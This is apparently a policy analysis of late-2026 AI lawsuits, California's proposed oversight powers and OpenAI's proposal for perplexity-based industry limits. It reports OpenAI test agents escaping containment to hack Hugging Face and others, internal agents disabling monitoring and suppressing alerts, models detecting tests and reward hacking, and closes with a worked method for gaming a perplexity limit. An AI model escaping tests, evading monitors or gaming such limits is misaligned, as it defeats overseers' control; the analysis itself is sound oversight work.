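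A civil case of this size can also easily take years, so if Wang is right about the coming year, the plaintiffs would need a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the trial. The judge would weigh their chance of winning and the harm to each side in the meantime. California normally requires whoever wins such an order to post a bond to cover the other side's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. If a freeze idled just a tenth of the roughly $140 billion that Meta is investing this year, it would cost Meta about $700 million a year at a 5% annual cost of capital, not counting lost sales or the other four companies' losses. A judge has some discretion over the amount of the bond, but it could stop the nonprofits even if they had a good case.

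Bot Mutiny relays a CBS News report of a separate suit with the opposite complaint, which accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. A lab that privately wanted a slowdown might even welcome losing to the nonprofits, because a court order would let it slow down without colluding with competitors. This is speculation about motives, and it would hardly apply to Meta, which the second suit doesn't name and whose chief executive has rejected a joint slowdown.

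### Could the plaintiffs use Wang's essay against Meta?

Under the general rules of evidence, the plaintiffs could probably use Wang's warning as evidence against Meta. Courts usually exclude statements made outside the courtroom, but they make an exception when one side quotes the other. In California, the exception covers a company's representatives if they had authority to speak for it on the subject. The plaintiffs would have a good argument that Wang had that authority, because he runs Meta's AI work and wrote about AI. Meta could reply that he was giving a personal opinion on his own X account. That would be harder to argue given his answer to Favreau, in which he defended Meta's safety record and referred to what "we" are doing.

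The plaintiffs have few admissions from Meta, so Wang's essay would strengthen their case against the company. The line they quote from Zuckerberg, about "making sure humanity maintains control over superintelligence", presents control as a task for the company. Wang finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of unconstrained self-improvement, the first practice on the plaintiffs' list. Zuckerberg wrote in his August essay that any lab that doesn't put substantial computing power into self-improvement will fall behind. With both essays, the plaintiffs could argue that Meta intends to do something its own chief AI officer thinks people may be unable to control.

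Wang wrote "fully unconstrained", so Meta can reasonably respond that its own research has constraints and cite the "rigorous processes" he described the next day. The plaintiffs would then ask what those processes are, and internal documents might help their case more than anything Wang wrote in public. The essay also does not show that Meta has broken a law or cost the plaintiffs any money.

If any candid statement by an executive can turn up in a legal complaint, company lawyers will tell executives to stop making such statements, and the public will know less about what the labs expect. Companies selling shares would still have to include warnings in their sale documents, as Anthropic did, but employees of companies that aren't selling shares have no such duty.

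### What the polls measure

The plaintiffs also appeal to public opinion. The web page with Public Citizen's announcement of the suit, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), links to an article headlined "Huge Majorities Want AI Stopped Immediately". Whether a poll can support such a headline depends on what the pollster asked.

Asking people whether AI is developing too fast, or whether they fear it, doesn't measure support for a ban. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may want a pause, safety tests, fewer data centres or slower job losses. Someone who is somewhat concerned about human survival can still oppose a drastic remedy. Pollsters could better measure support for a halt by asking whether people would still back one if it delayed new medicines or if China carried on.

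## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, four days after the nonprofits went to court, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, also in San Francisco Superior Court. His case is much narrower than theirs and concerns AI agents that escaped OpenAI's tests and hacked another company in July. Bonta could win even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced the suit, describes the subject in its headline as "Cybersecurity Incidents".

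The suit can't be a response to Wang, who published his essay six days later. The suit and the essay were in the news together because Bonta repeated his accusations in his weekly newsletter on 22 November, the day the essay came out. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) called this a "rare public revelation", although Bonta's office had announced the suit when he filed it. Giella's article on Wang also mentions Governor Gavin Newsom's plan for state oversight of AI, which Newsom had released on 18 November, four days before the essay.

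### The attack on Hugging Face

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* sets out the state's allegations. The July attack, which the nonprofits also cite, hit Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to the Associated Press story *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

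OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, could hack. *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), which several state attorneys general sent on 4 August, quotes OpenAI's description of the test. Both models ran without the classifiers that normally stop OpenAI's models from pursuing high-risk cyber activity. A lab has good reason to switch these off, to learn what a model could do if someone else removed them. But the test environment alone then has to contain the model, and California alleges that OpenAI's was "flawed and exploitable".

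Bonta's lawyers also list attacks on the Wikimedia Foundation and the code repository RubyGems, and a case in which agents got administrator access to the OpenAI system that stores the company's own passwords and keys (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems. It also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of those agents may never have left OpenAI's systems, so this doesn't necessarily mean 80 break-ins.

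The state's lawyers dismiss talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies" and write of "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", because OpenAI could defend it as an accident if nobody could have foreseen what the agents did. They therefore stress that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents were already getting out. Wang described Claude as an alien mind, but Bonta wants the judge to see a company that ran a dangerous experiment carelessly.

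The case concerns loss of control in a more ordinary sense than Wang's. He worries about systems that people couldn't control however hard they tried, whereas OpenAI's agents got away at least partly because nobody was watching closely enough. The complaint mentions recursive self-improvement as a reason safeguards matter and quotes current and former OpenAI employees who fear an "irreversible loss of control in the very near term", but these passages are background that the state doesn't have to prove.

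A later incident is closer to Wang's concern. Boone reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. Isolating tests more securely would not have prevented this, because the agents were already working inside the company.

### What the state has to prove

Bonta relies on public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law, as the nonprofits do. He accuses OpenAI of endangering the public through its testing and of misleading people about how safe that testing was.

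The deception claim looks easier to prove. The state can contrast OpenAI's assurances of strict control and constant oversight with the fact that OpenAI learned of a two-day attack from the victim. But winning this claim might not change much, since OpenAI could comply by describing its tests more modestly and keep running them the same way.

The nuisance claim could change the tests themselves. OpenAI can answer that the July attack is over and that it has since fixed the problem, which is probably why the state emphasises the other incidents and the disabled monitoring. Nuisance cases can also be slow. Santa Clara County sued paint manufacturers over lead paint in 2000, several other local governments joined, and the case ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement. The appeals court in that case also required proof that the companies had known about the hazard, and OpenAI's own warnings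 may help the state prove that OpenAI knew.

Stanciuc reports that the state wants fines of $2,500 per violation, so the total depends almost entirely on how a judge counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control counts, OpenAI would owe $200,000, a tiny sum for the company. If each Californian who received a misleading assurance counts, and there were a million of them, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Judges have used large counts before. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations.

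Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. Those profits would be hard to calculate because a test earns nothing by itself. The state would have to trace them to sales of models that OpenAI developed with the help of such tests.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He also said the company would keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide safety standards.

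This is a press statement, not a legal defence. California defendants normally have 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond in court, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before mid-December.

The complaint about being singled out is partly fair, since Anthropic and Meta have had incidents too. But it is a weak defence, because other labs' incidents don't excuse OpenAI's. If every major lab knew about the problem, OpenAI will also find it harder to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the attack. OpenAI's own account may hurt it as well. In August it called the attack a "warning shot", according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026), and wrote that agents could take dangerous actions "without proper safeguards". Bonta's lawyers will presumably ask why those safeguards weren't in place.

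### How the suit could restrain OpenAI

States tried gentler methods before California sued. The August letter demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that led to the attack until it could show that it could do it responsibly, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The letter was not binding, and Alabama followed it with a subpoena on 21 August. Bonta sent his own subpoena in September.

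Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI but got little in response. Derek Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state as saying that the company's response included blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". OpenAI may have had decent reasons for some of the redactions, since a full account of how the agents escaped could help hackers, and some victims may want privacy.

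The lawsuit gives Bonta stronger tools for getting evidence. His lawyers can demand internal documents and question engineers under oath, and a judge can penalise OpenAI for refusing. The judge can also keep sensitive material from the public. The lawsuit doesn't directly change how OpenAI trains a model, but it could establish who knew that the test environment leaked and who decided to carry on. The answers would affect what the state can demand later.

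An injunction could directly affect development. A judge might require OpenAI to cut its test machines off from the internet, have people watch dangerous tests as they run, and tell victims promptly. Bonta is better placed than the nonprofits to get an order before trial. The state doesn't have to post a bond, and if a public authority is reasonably likely to win a case like this, California courts generally presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. OpenAI could try to rebut that presumption by showing it would suffer grave harm.

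The wording of an order would matter a lot, because a ban on testing models with their guardrails off would stop some of the experiments that show how dangerous the models are. OpenAI could still train its models but would know less about them. It would be safer to let the tests continue in an environment that outsiders had checked.

Even a well-written order of this kind would not limit how capable a model may become. OpenAI could obey it and still let its models recursively improve themselves in a sealed data centre. The order would better address Wang's worry if it also covered the agents that OpenAI uses for its own research. Requiring people to monitor those agents would make running thousands of them expensive, and might slow self-improvement a little.

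Most other state suits against OpenAI are about its products. At least eight states accuse the company of harming children and deceiving adults through ChatGPT. Florida, for example, asked the court to bar OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*. OpenAI could comply by changing its sign-up process, without affecting its next model. The exception is Florida's later request for outside oversight of new models.

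Bonta's case may be most likely to end in a settlement. The two sides could avoid a trial by agreeing on terms, which would become enforceable once a judge approved them. OpenAI could also accept conditions that a judge might hesitate to impose, such as an inspector with access to its research systems.

Bonta has already tried something similar. Before he cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. The attack still happened, and the committee may have reviewed the models properly but had no say over the test environment, or it may not have worked at all. Either way, a new settlement would need specific rules for testing and someone outside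 the company to check that OpenAI follows them.

Any order or settlement would bind only OpenAI. But the other big labs also do business in California, and a win would give Bonta a template for suing them.

### Newsom's plan

Newsom's plan would set rules in advance for every lab, whereas a lawsuit mostly deals with what a company has already done. The plan began with an executive order in September, which revived parts of a Scott Wiener bill that Newsom had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). In the order, Newsom asked experts to consider a shutdown power but did not create one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

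The state published the resulting recommendations on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), California would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent safety tests during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to prepare ways to shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement. Khari Johnson reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

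Companies would have 48 hours to report most safety incidents, down from 15 days, and would still have 24 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk. If the deadline is counted from when a company discovers an incident, as it is under current law, a shorter one would have done little to limit the Hugging Face attack, which ended before OpenAI knew about it. Independent testing of the environment beforehand might have helped more.

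California's frontier AI law, SB 53, already requires labs to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek civil penalties from labs that break the law, but the reports are exempt from public records requests, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone, although it has a separate category for models that deceive their developers. That may be why the title page of Bonta's complaint cites two much older laws instead.

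The power to cap self-improvement is the part that best fits Wang's essay, but its scope is unclear. Newsom's office defines self-improvement as a model designing its successor "without human input", which leaves the same loophole as the word "autonomously" does in the order the nonprofits want. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, described the same proposal as a ban, but a power to set a cap is weaker because an official has to decide to use it and choose the level.

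None of this is law yet, and Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). The article comes from Newsom's own office, so everyone in it predictably supports the plan, though some wanted faster action. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI, asked Newsom to call a special session of the legislature or use his existing powers.

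### The conflict with Washington

Newsom said Trump "shrugs his shoulders" and leaves regulation to the companies. Trump has also tried to stop states from regulating AI themselves. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules, but the idea came back that autumn as a provision in a defence bill. Bonta joined a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general who opposed it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

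Newsom's plan would be an obvious target because it applies specifically to AI. Bonta's suit is less exposed because it relies on nuisance and unfair competition law, which apply to paint makers and car dealers as well as AI labs. The ten-year ban that the Senate rejected exempted general laws of this kind. OpenAI could still argue that a new federal law bars a state judge from deciding how the company tests its models. If Democrats in Congress trade away state AI rules for federal ones, the deal could cancel Newsom's plan before it takes effect and leave the lawsuit as California's main way to restrain a lab.

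## OpenAI's proposal for limits based on perplexity

In "Perplexity and Intelligence", published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asks AI companies to promise not to pass a certain level on a shared score based on perplexity until they can understand and monitor what they have built. The companies would limit themselves by agreement, without a statute or court order. Labs routinely use this score in their own research, but OpenAI had never before published it for its models.

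### What log-perplexity measures

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each point gives every possible next token a probability. To score the model, researchers take text it hasn't trained on and look up the probability it gave to the token that really came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words, and the researcher notes how likely it thought "chocolate" was. After doing this for every token, the researcher takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

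log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(next token)

The sum covers all *N* tokens of the test text. A model that gave every actual token a probability of 1 would score 0. Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, which average 1.03. The third token accounts for about three quarters of the total, so a few badly predicted tokens can matter more than many well-predicted ones.

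Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of this average. GPT-3.5's score of 0.99 gives a perplexity of 2.69, and a score of 0.76 gives 2.14. The second model is about as unsure, on average, as someone choosing between slightly more than two equally likely tokens. (With base-2 logarithms the results would be 1.99 and 1.69, but Pachocki treats log-perplexity as the same thing as cross-entropy loss, which labs normally compute with natural logarithms.)

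The score also measures how well a model can compress text. A good predictor makes the compressed file smaller, because the file has to contain little more than corrections to the predictor's mistakes. Dividing log-perplexity by ln 2 gives bits per token, which is 1.43 for GPT-3.5 and 1.10 for a model that scores 0.76. The better model could therefore compress the same text into a file about 23% smaller.

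### From compression to intelligence

Pachocki argues that modern AI techniques are mostly ways to harness the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a huge amount of data. On this view, prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for good results) bring out abilities that pretraining already created. Pachocki calls the pretrained model "an alien mind", according to the Chinese technology report *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026).

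Pachocki published an essay called "An Alien Mind" in September. Wang used nearly the same phrase about Claude in his own essay, and may have got it from Pachocki. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, describes Pachocki's essay as an earlier warning that nobody was ready.

To support the argument, Pachocki published scores for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and connected certain levels with new abilities.

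| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 (recent models) | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
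| 0.68–0.70 (expected) | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, of unknown kind |

The third column is one divided by the perplexity. It is a geometric average, so bad guesses lower it sharply. Pachocki recalls OpenAI staff watching in their workplace chat as a model kept producing answers to problems that researchers had thought about for years.

OpenAI matched the abilities in the table to the scores afterwards, although the table makes it look as if reaching each score produced the abilities listed with it. Yudkowsky pointed out, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki doesn't claim to know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70 either, and says that labs may not be testing for it today. The range is therefore an extrapolation from a few unexpected abilities, but it is still a reason for caution,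 since the last two were hacking and research mathematics.

Pachocki also worries about that range because he expects the main ways of checking a model to work less well as models approach it, since models will more often detect that someone is testing or training them. These checks include chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Meanwhile, AI has begun to contribute ideas for pretraining. He thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, even if people are still involved in the research.

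### The rule, step by step

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the whole paragraph in which Pachocki sets out the rule. It has four steps:

1. The labs agree on a key measure that they can track across companies, using perplexity "and other measurements".
2. They set a first limit and commit not to develop models beyond it.
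3. They write down what they would concretely have to achieve before going further. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.
4. Once they have achieved it, they go on to the next limit, which has its own milestone.

Pachocki also wants shared norms for evaluating models at these levels and for looking for flaws in each lab's safety case, its evidence-based argument that a model is safe enough. Labs would have to do this by the time they first use a model, which seems to include use inside the company.

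Pachocki doesn't specify a number for the first limit, a date or an enforcer. He says what he expects at 0.70 but doesn't propose it as the first limit. Each lab would presumably measure its own models and decide whether it had kept its promise. When critics objected to details, three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, answered that the company wasn't making a specific proposal. That is a fair answer for an opening essay, but it means rival labs have nothing definite to accept or refuse yet.

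The milestone needs as much work as the number. "A successor to chain-of-thought monitoring" describes a kind of tool without saying how well it must work, and the lab that builds it will be inclined to think it good enough. A usable milestone would include a test, such as requiring the monitor to catch a stated share of deliberately planted sabotage in models close to the limit. Even then, a model that recognises the test could behave well only while it is being tested.

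Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting under Davidmanheim's post, doubts that anyone knows or will soon learn how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. If he is right, labs that kept their promise would stay at the first limit indefinitely. But so much money depends on the next model that labs might well settle for weaker evidence.

The rule has an advantage over the other proposals to restrain self-improvement. Casar's narrower ban, the order the nonprofits want and Newsom's plan all depend in some way on how much of the research AI does, which a lab can easily disguise. Pachocki's measure applies, as he puts it, "regardless of the degree of automation", because a model that scores 0.70 gets that score whether people or other models designed it.

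Labs can also track a model's perplexity during training and estimate the final value from smaller runs, so they could stop before passing a limit.

Perplexity also has an advantage over the compute thresholds in the bills before Congress, because it falls when a lab finds a more efficient method. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus and was speaking personally, who called it much better than compute alone for this reason but doubted whether it is exactly the right measure. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to an Anthropic co-founder quoted in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), so a compute threshold at that level would already miss them.

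Sam Altman backed Pachocki at once. He called the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile" and hoped the field could agree to common limits. He thought a discussion of perplexity could help labs establish the safety standards they had promised in the White House Accord.

According to Stanciuc, Altman and Pachocki had both said earlier that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI could have followed that principle by announcing a limit for itself on 22 November and inviting its rivals to match it. Instead, it gave away some commercially useful information, a smaller sacrifice but more than most labs had made.

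### How fast the scores are falling

If models are decades away from 0.70, the labs have time to work out the details. Cotra and Denain (2026), of the nonprofit METR, examined OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. OpenAI had measured 13 models on a fixed set of unseen text from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain plotted the scores against release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. They left out an unreleased internal model.

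The best breakpoint was in February 2026. Before it, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year, and after it by about 0.156 a year, which is 7.1 times as fast. The time a model would need to get from 0.76 to 0.70 is then

(0.76 − 0.70) / 0.156 ≈ 0.38 years, or about 4.6 months.

At the old rate, the same step would take 2.7 years. Reaching 0.68, the bottom of Pachocki's range, would take about six months at the new rate and 3.6 years at the old rate. At the new rate, the labs would have to agree on a measure, a limit and a milestone within months, and some of that time has already passed, because a model with a score of 0.76 exists.

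The faster estimate relies on less than a year of data. METR later put the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If the old rate is still 0.022, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about eight months at the low end of that range and a little over three at the high end.

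LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) for a less dramatic explanation of the break, in which OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as the combined result of two years of research. After the fix, the company could quickly use computing power that it hadn't been able to use well before. This would produce a steep fall without any lasting change in the speed of research. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

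The two explanations give different forecasts. If 2026 was a year of catching up, the average over the whole period is a better guide than either of METR's slopes. The score fell from 0.91 at GPT-4's release in March 2023 to about 0.76 in autumn 2026, or roughly 0.04 a year. At that pace, a further drop of 0.06 would take almost a year and a half. That seems a more sensible central guess than 4.6 months, though a lab that wants to be safe can't plan around that guess alone.

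Broader measures of ability show no matching break, which is also puzzling. These include the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and METR's own index. In a note of 5 December, METR researchers suggested that before 2026 OpenAI's models may have improved mainly by making better use of a large number of output tokens, for example when reasoning at length before answering, and since then mainly through better prediction. Better use of output tokens can raise benchmark results even if log-perplexity barely changes. METR calls such notes unfinished and less thoroughly reviewed than its reports.

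If that explanation is correct, perplexity understated OpenAI's progress until early 2026 and has exaggerated the acceleration since. Anthropic's pretraining scores also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear, partly because they were already falling steadily. This is weak evidence against the idea that OpenAI's earlier trouble alone explains the break.

Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. This chart would show how much of the improvement came from bigger training runs, which soon run into shortages of chips and power, and how much came from better methods, which AI might help to find.

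### Comparing labs that split text differently

Each lab designs its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Shorter tokens are easier to predict, because the start of a word usually indicates the rest. Anthropic's models will therefore have lower perplexity per token and seem closer to any fixed limit than equally good OpenAI models.

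An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Lab A's tokens average four characters, and its model's log-perplexity is 0.80 per token, or 0.20 per character. On the same text, Lab B's tokens average three characters, and its model's log-perplexity is 0.66 per token, or 0.22 per character. Lab A's model is the better predictor, but a limit of 0.70 per token would stop Lab B and let Lab A continue.

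The lab could also do this on purpose. A company whose model scores 0.69 under a limit of 0.70 could switch to tokens that are 10% longer, which would raise the score to about 0.76 even if the new model predicted text as well as the old one.

OpenAI's employees replied that it isn't hard to adjust for tokenizers, and they are right. Labs can divide the total by the number of characters or, better, bytes, since a Chinese character carries more information than a Latin letter. Davidmanheim accepts that the phrase "other measurements" leaves room for this. The remaining complaint is that a company that wants a common rule shouldn't leave its competitors to explain why the first version would be unfair to them. This is a reasonable complaint, but it isn't a reason to reject perplexity.

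Tokenizers may have distorted OpenAI's own chart too. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published scores may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which usually means longer tokens and higher scores. If the scores are uncorrected, the change could account for part of the long flat stretch after GPT-4 and make the break in 2026 look more abrupt than it was.

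### Whose text to test on

OpenAI tests its models on the company's internal code, which is useful because other developers' models, and probably OpenAI's earlier ones, were not trained on it. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, objected that newer models are trained on a higher proportion of code, so they may have improved more at predicting code than in general. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's wider concern that the shape of the graph is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it, but concedes that it could be. OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

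Evidence from September makes the worry more serious. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han trained small models with the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, in various combinations. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, while better recipes made it only 3.7 times as efficient. They considered it obvious that they couldn't rank these models by their loss on one fixed dataset, because the models had trained on different data. A model gets a low loss on text that resembles its training data, regardless of its other abilities.

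Their largest models used 10¹⁹ operations, a millionth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill, so the exact proportions may not hold for frontier models. But labs do keep changing their training data, and there is no obvious reason the problem would disappear at a larger scale.

Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, published on LessWrong on 30 November, offers some reassurance. Ivanov scored open-weight models on three mixtures of text: web pages, code and miscellaneous material. The three scores were closely correlated, and his main result hardly depended on which he used. Scores on single datasets agreed less consistently. A common standard should therefore use a broad mixture, which would also be fairer to a lab that doesn't specialise in code.

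A shared test set also creates a practical problem, because if the labs publish it, the text will end up in training data and every score will improve without the models getting better. If each lab keeps using private text, nobody can compare the scores. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that Anthropic measures its models on its own code, so readers can compare the slope of its curve with OpenAI's but not the values. The labs could ask an outside body to keep a secret test set and run the test. They could also use text written after every model had finished training, as Ivanov did, and rescore a few old models each time to keep the scale constant.

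Even with perfect test data, nobody would know how low the score can go. Programmers choose names and write comments that no predictor could guess, so a perfect model would still score above 0. 杨 reports that Pachocki acknowledges this unknown floor, and that small drops close to it may bring large gains in ability. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third of the remaining avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but 13% if it is 0.30. The labs could easily space their limits evenly by score and still allow a far larger gain in ability at the last step than at any earlier one.

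### Progress outside pretraining

Perplexity leaves out everything a model gains after pretraining, and OpenAI's recent history shows how much that can be. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared OpenAI's scores with Anthropic's own index of finished models' abilities in the reply that Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gave to Pachocki. oaoage lists some of the results:

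| Model | Log-perplexity (approximate) | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length, and both scored 15 to 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in perplexity. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, rose from 130 to 140 with almost the same loss.

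If the labs had agreed in 2023, just after GPT-4, on a first limit of 0.90, neither o1 nor o3 would have broken it. GPT-4.5 would have, although it was less capable than o3. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so such a limit might have allowed nearly all the progress the public saw in those years.

Pachocki knows that step-by-step reasoning doesn't lower perplexity. He could answer that GPT-4's pretraining made the reasoning models possible, which fits his view that later training brings out abilities the model already has. But a safety limit has to cover what people can get a model to do, and with GPT-4, that took more than a year to become clear.

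Ivanov tried to measure the size of the gap. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from the model's release date and the log-perplexity of its base model. He corrected the perplexities for differences between tokenizers. The formula explains about 90% of the variation in the scores. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. The scores of the best open-weight models rose by 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed perplexity was 52% as fast, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

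If the same holds for the big closed labs, a limit on perplexity would roughly halve the speed of progress rather than stop it. If the labs reached the first limit and then needed three years to build a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, their models would improve in that time by as much as they normally would in about a year and a half. Ivanov thinks this could still be better than nothing, and that half speed might even be the right speed.

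Ivanov isn't sure the estimate applies to closed models, and it could be wrong in either direction. A lab that couldn't improve its pretraining would move people and chips to reinforcement learning, and progress there would presumably speed up. But OpenAI's pretraining has improved unusually fast in 2026, so a cap now might slow progress more than it would have in the period Ivanov studied.

The shift to reinforcement learning could also make models more dangerous. Kaplan argues that it carries a greater risk of AI behaving in ways its developers didn't intend, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A model that can earn its reward by cheating in a faulty environment may learn to cheat. If a perplexity limit led labs to build many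 more environments in a hurry, it would increase this risk while reducing another.

The obvious remedy is to also limit the abilities of finished models, which Pachocki's "other measurements" would allow. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, would go further and replace perplexity with tests of how agents behave in isolated environments. O'Shei says that perplexity can't show what an agent will do when given access to other software. This is true, but Pachocki uses perplexity to decide when labs must stop, and the milestone is supposed to decide whether they may go on. Behaviour tests alone would also depend on models not noticing the test, and Pachocki expects models to notice more and more often.

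Stein-Perlman objects to limits on models in general. Researchers at a lab that has stopped at 0.70 can keep finding better methods. When the limit lifts, or when someone steals the methods and starts racing, models could improve suddenly as all those methods are put to use. He would rather cap the computing power that labs may use, or make them wait before deploying a model. This objection seems strong against a long pause at one level, but it matters less if the labs need only a few months to reach their milestone.

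### Making a score look worse

Labs normally try to lower perplexity, but under a limit, a lab that wanted to continue would have a reason to report a high perplexity. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing that letter, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so the model's perplexity is infinite no matter how intelligent it is.

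A subtler version would be enough to evade a limit. A developer could make a model with a true score of 0.70 give the right answer a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.5 on one token in every hundred. Each such token adds ln(0.5/0.001), or about 6.2, to the total, so the average rises by 0.062. The model now scores 0.76 and appears four and a half months less advanced, by METR's faster estimate. The developer could choose tokens that hardly matter for useful work, or undo the damage in later training.

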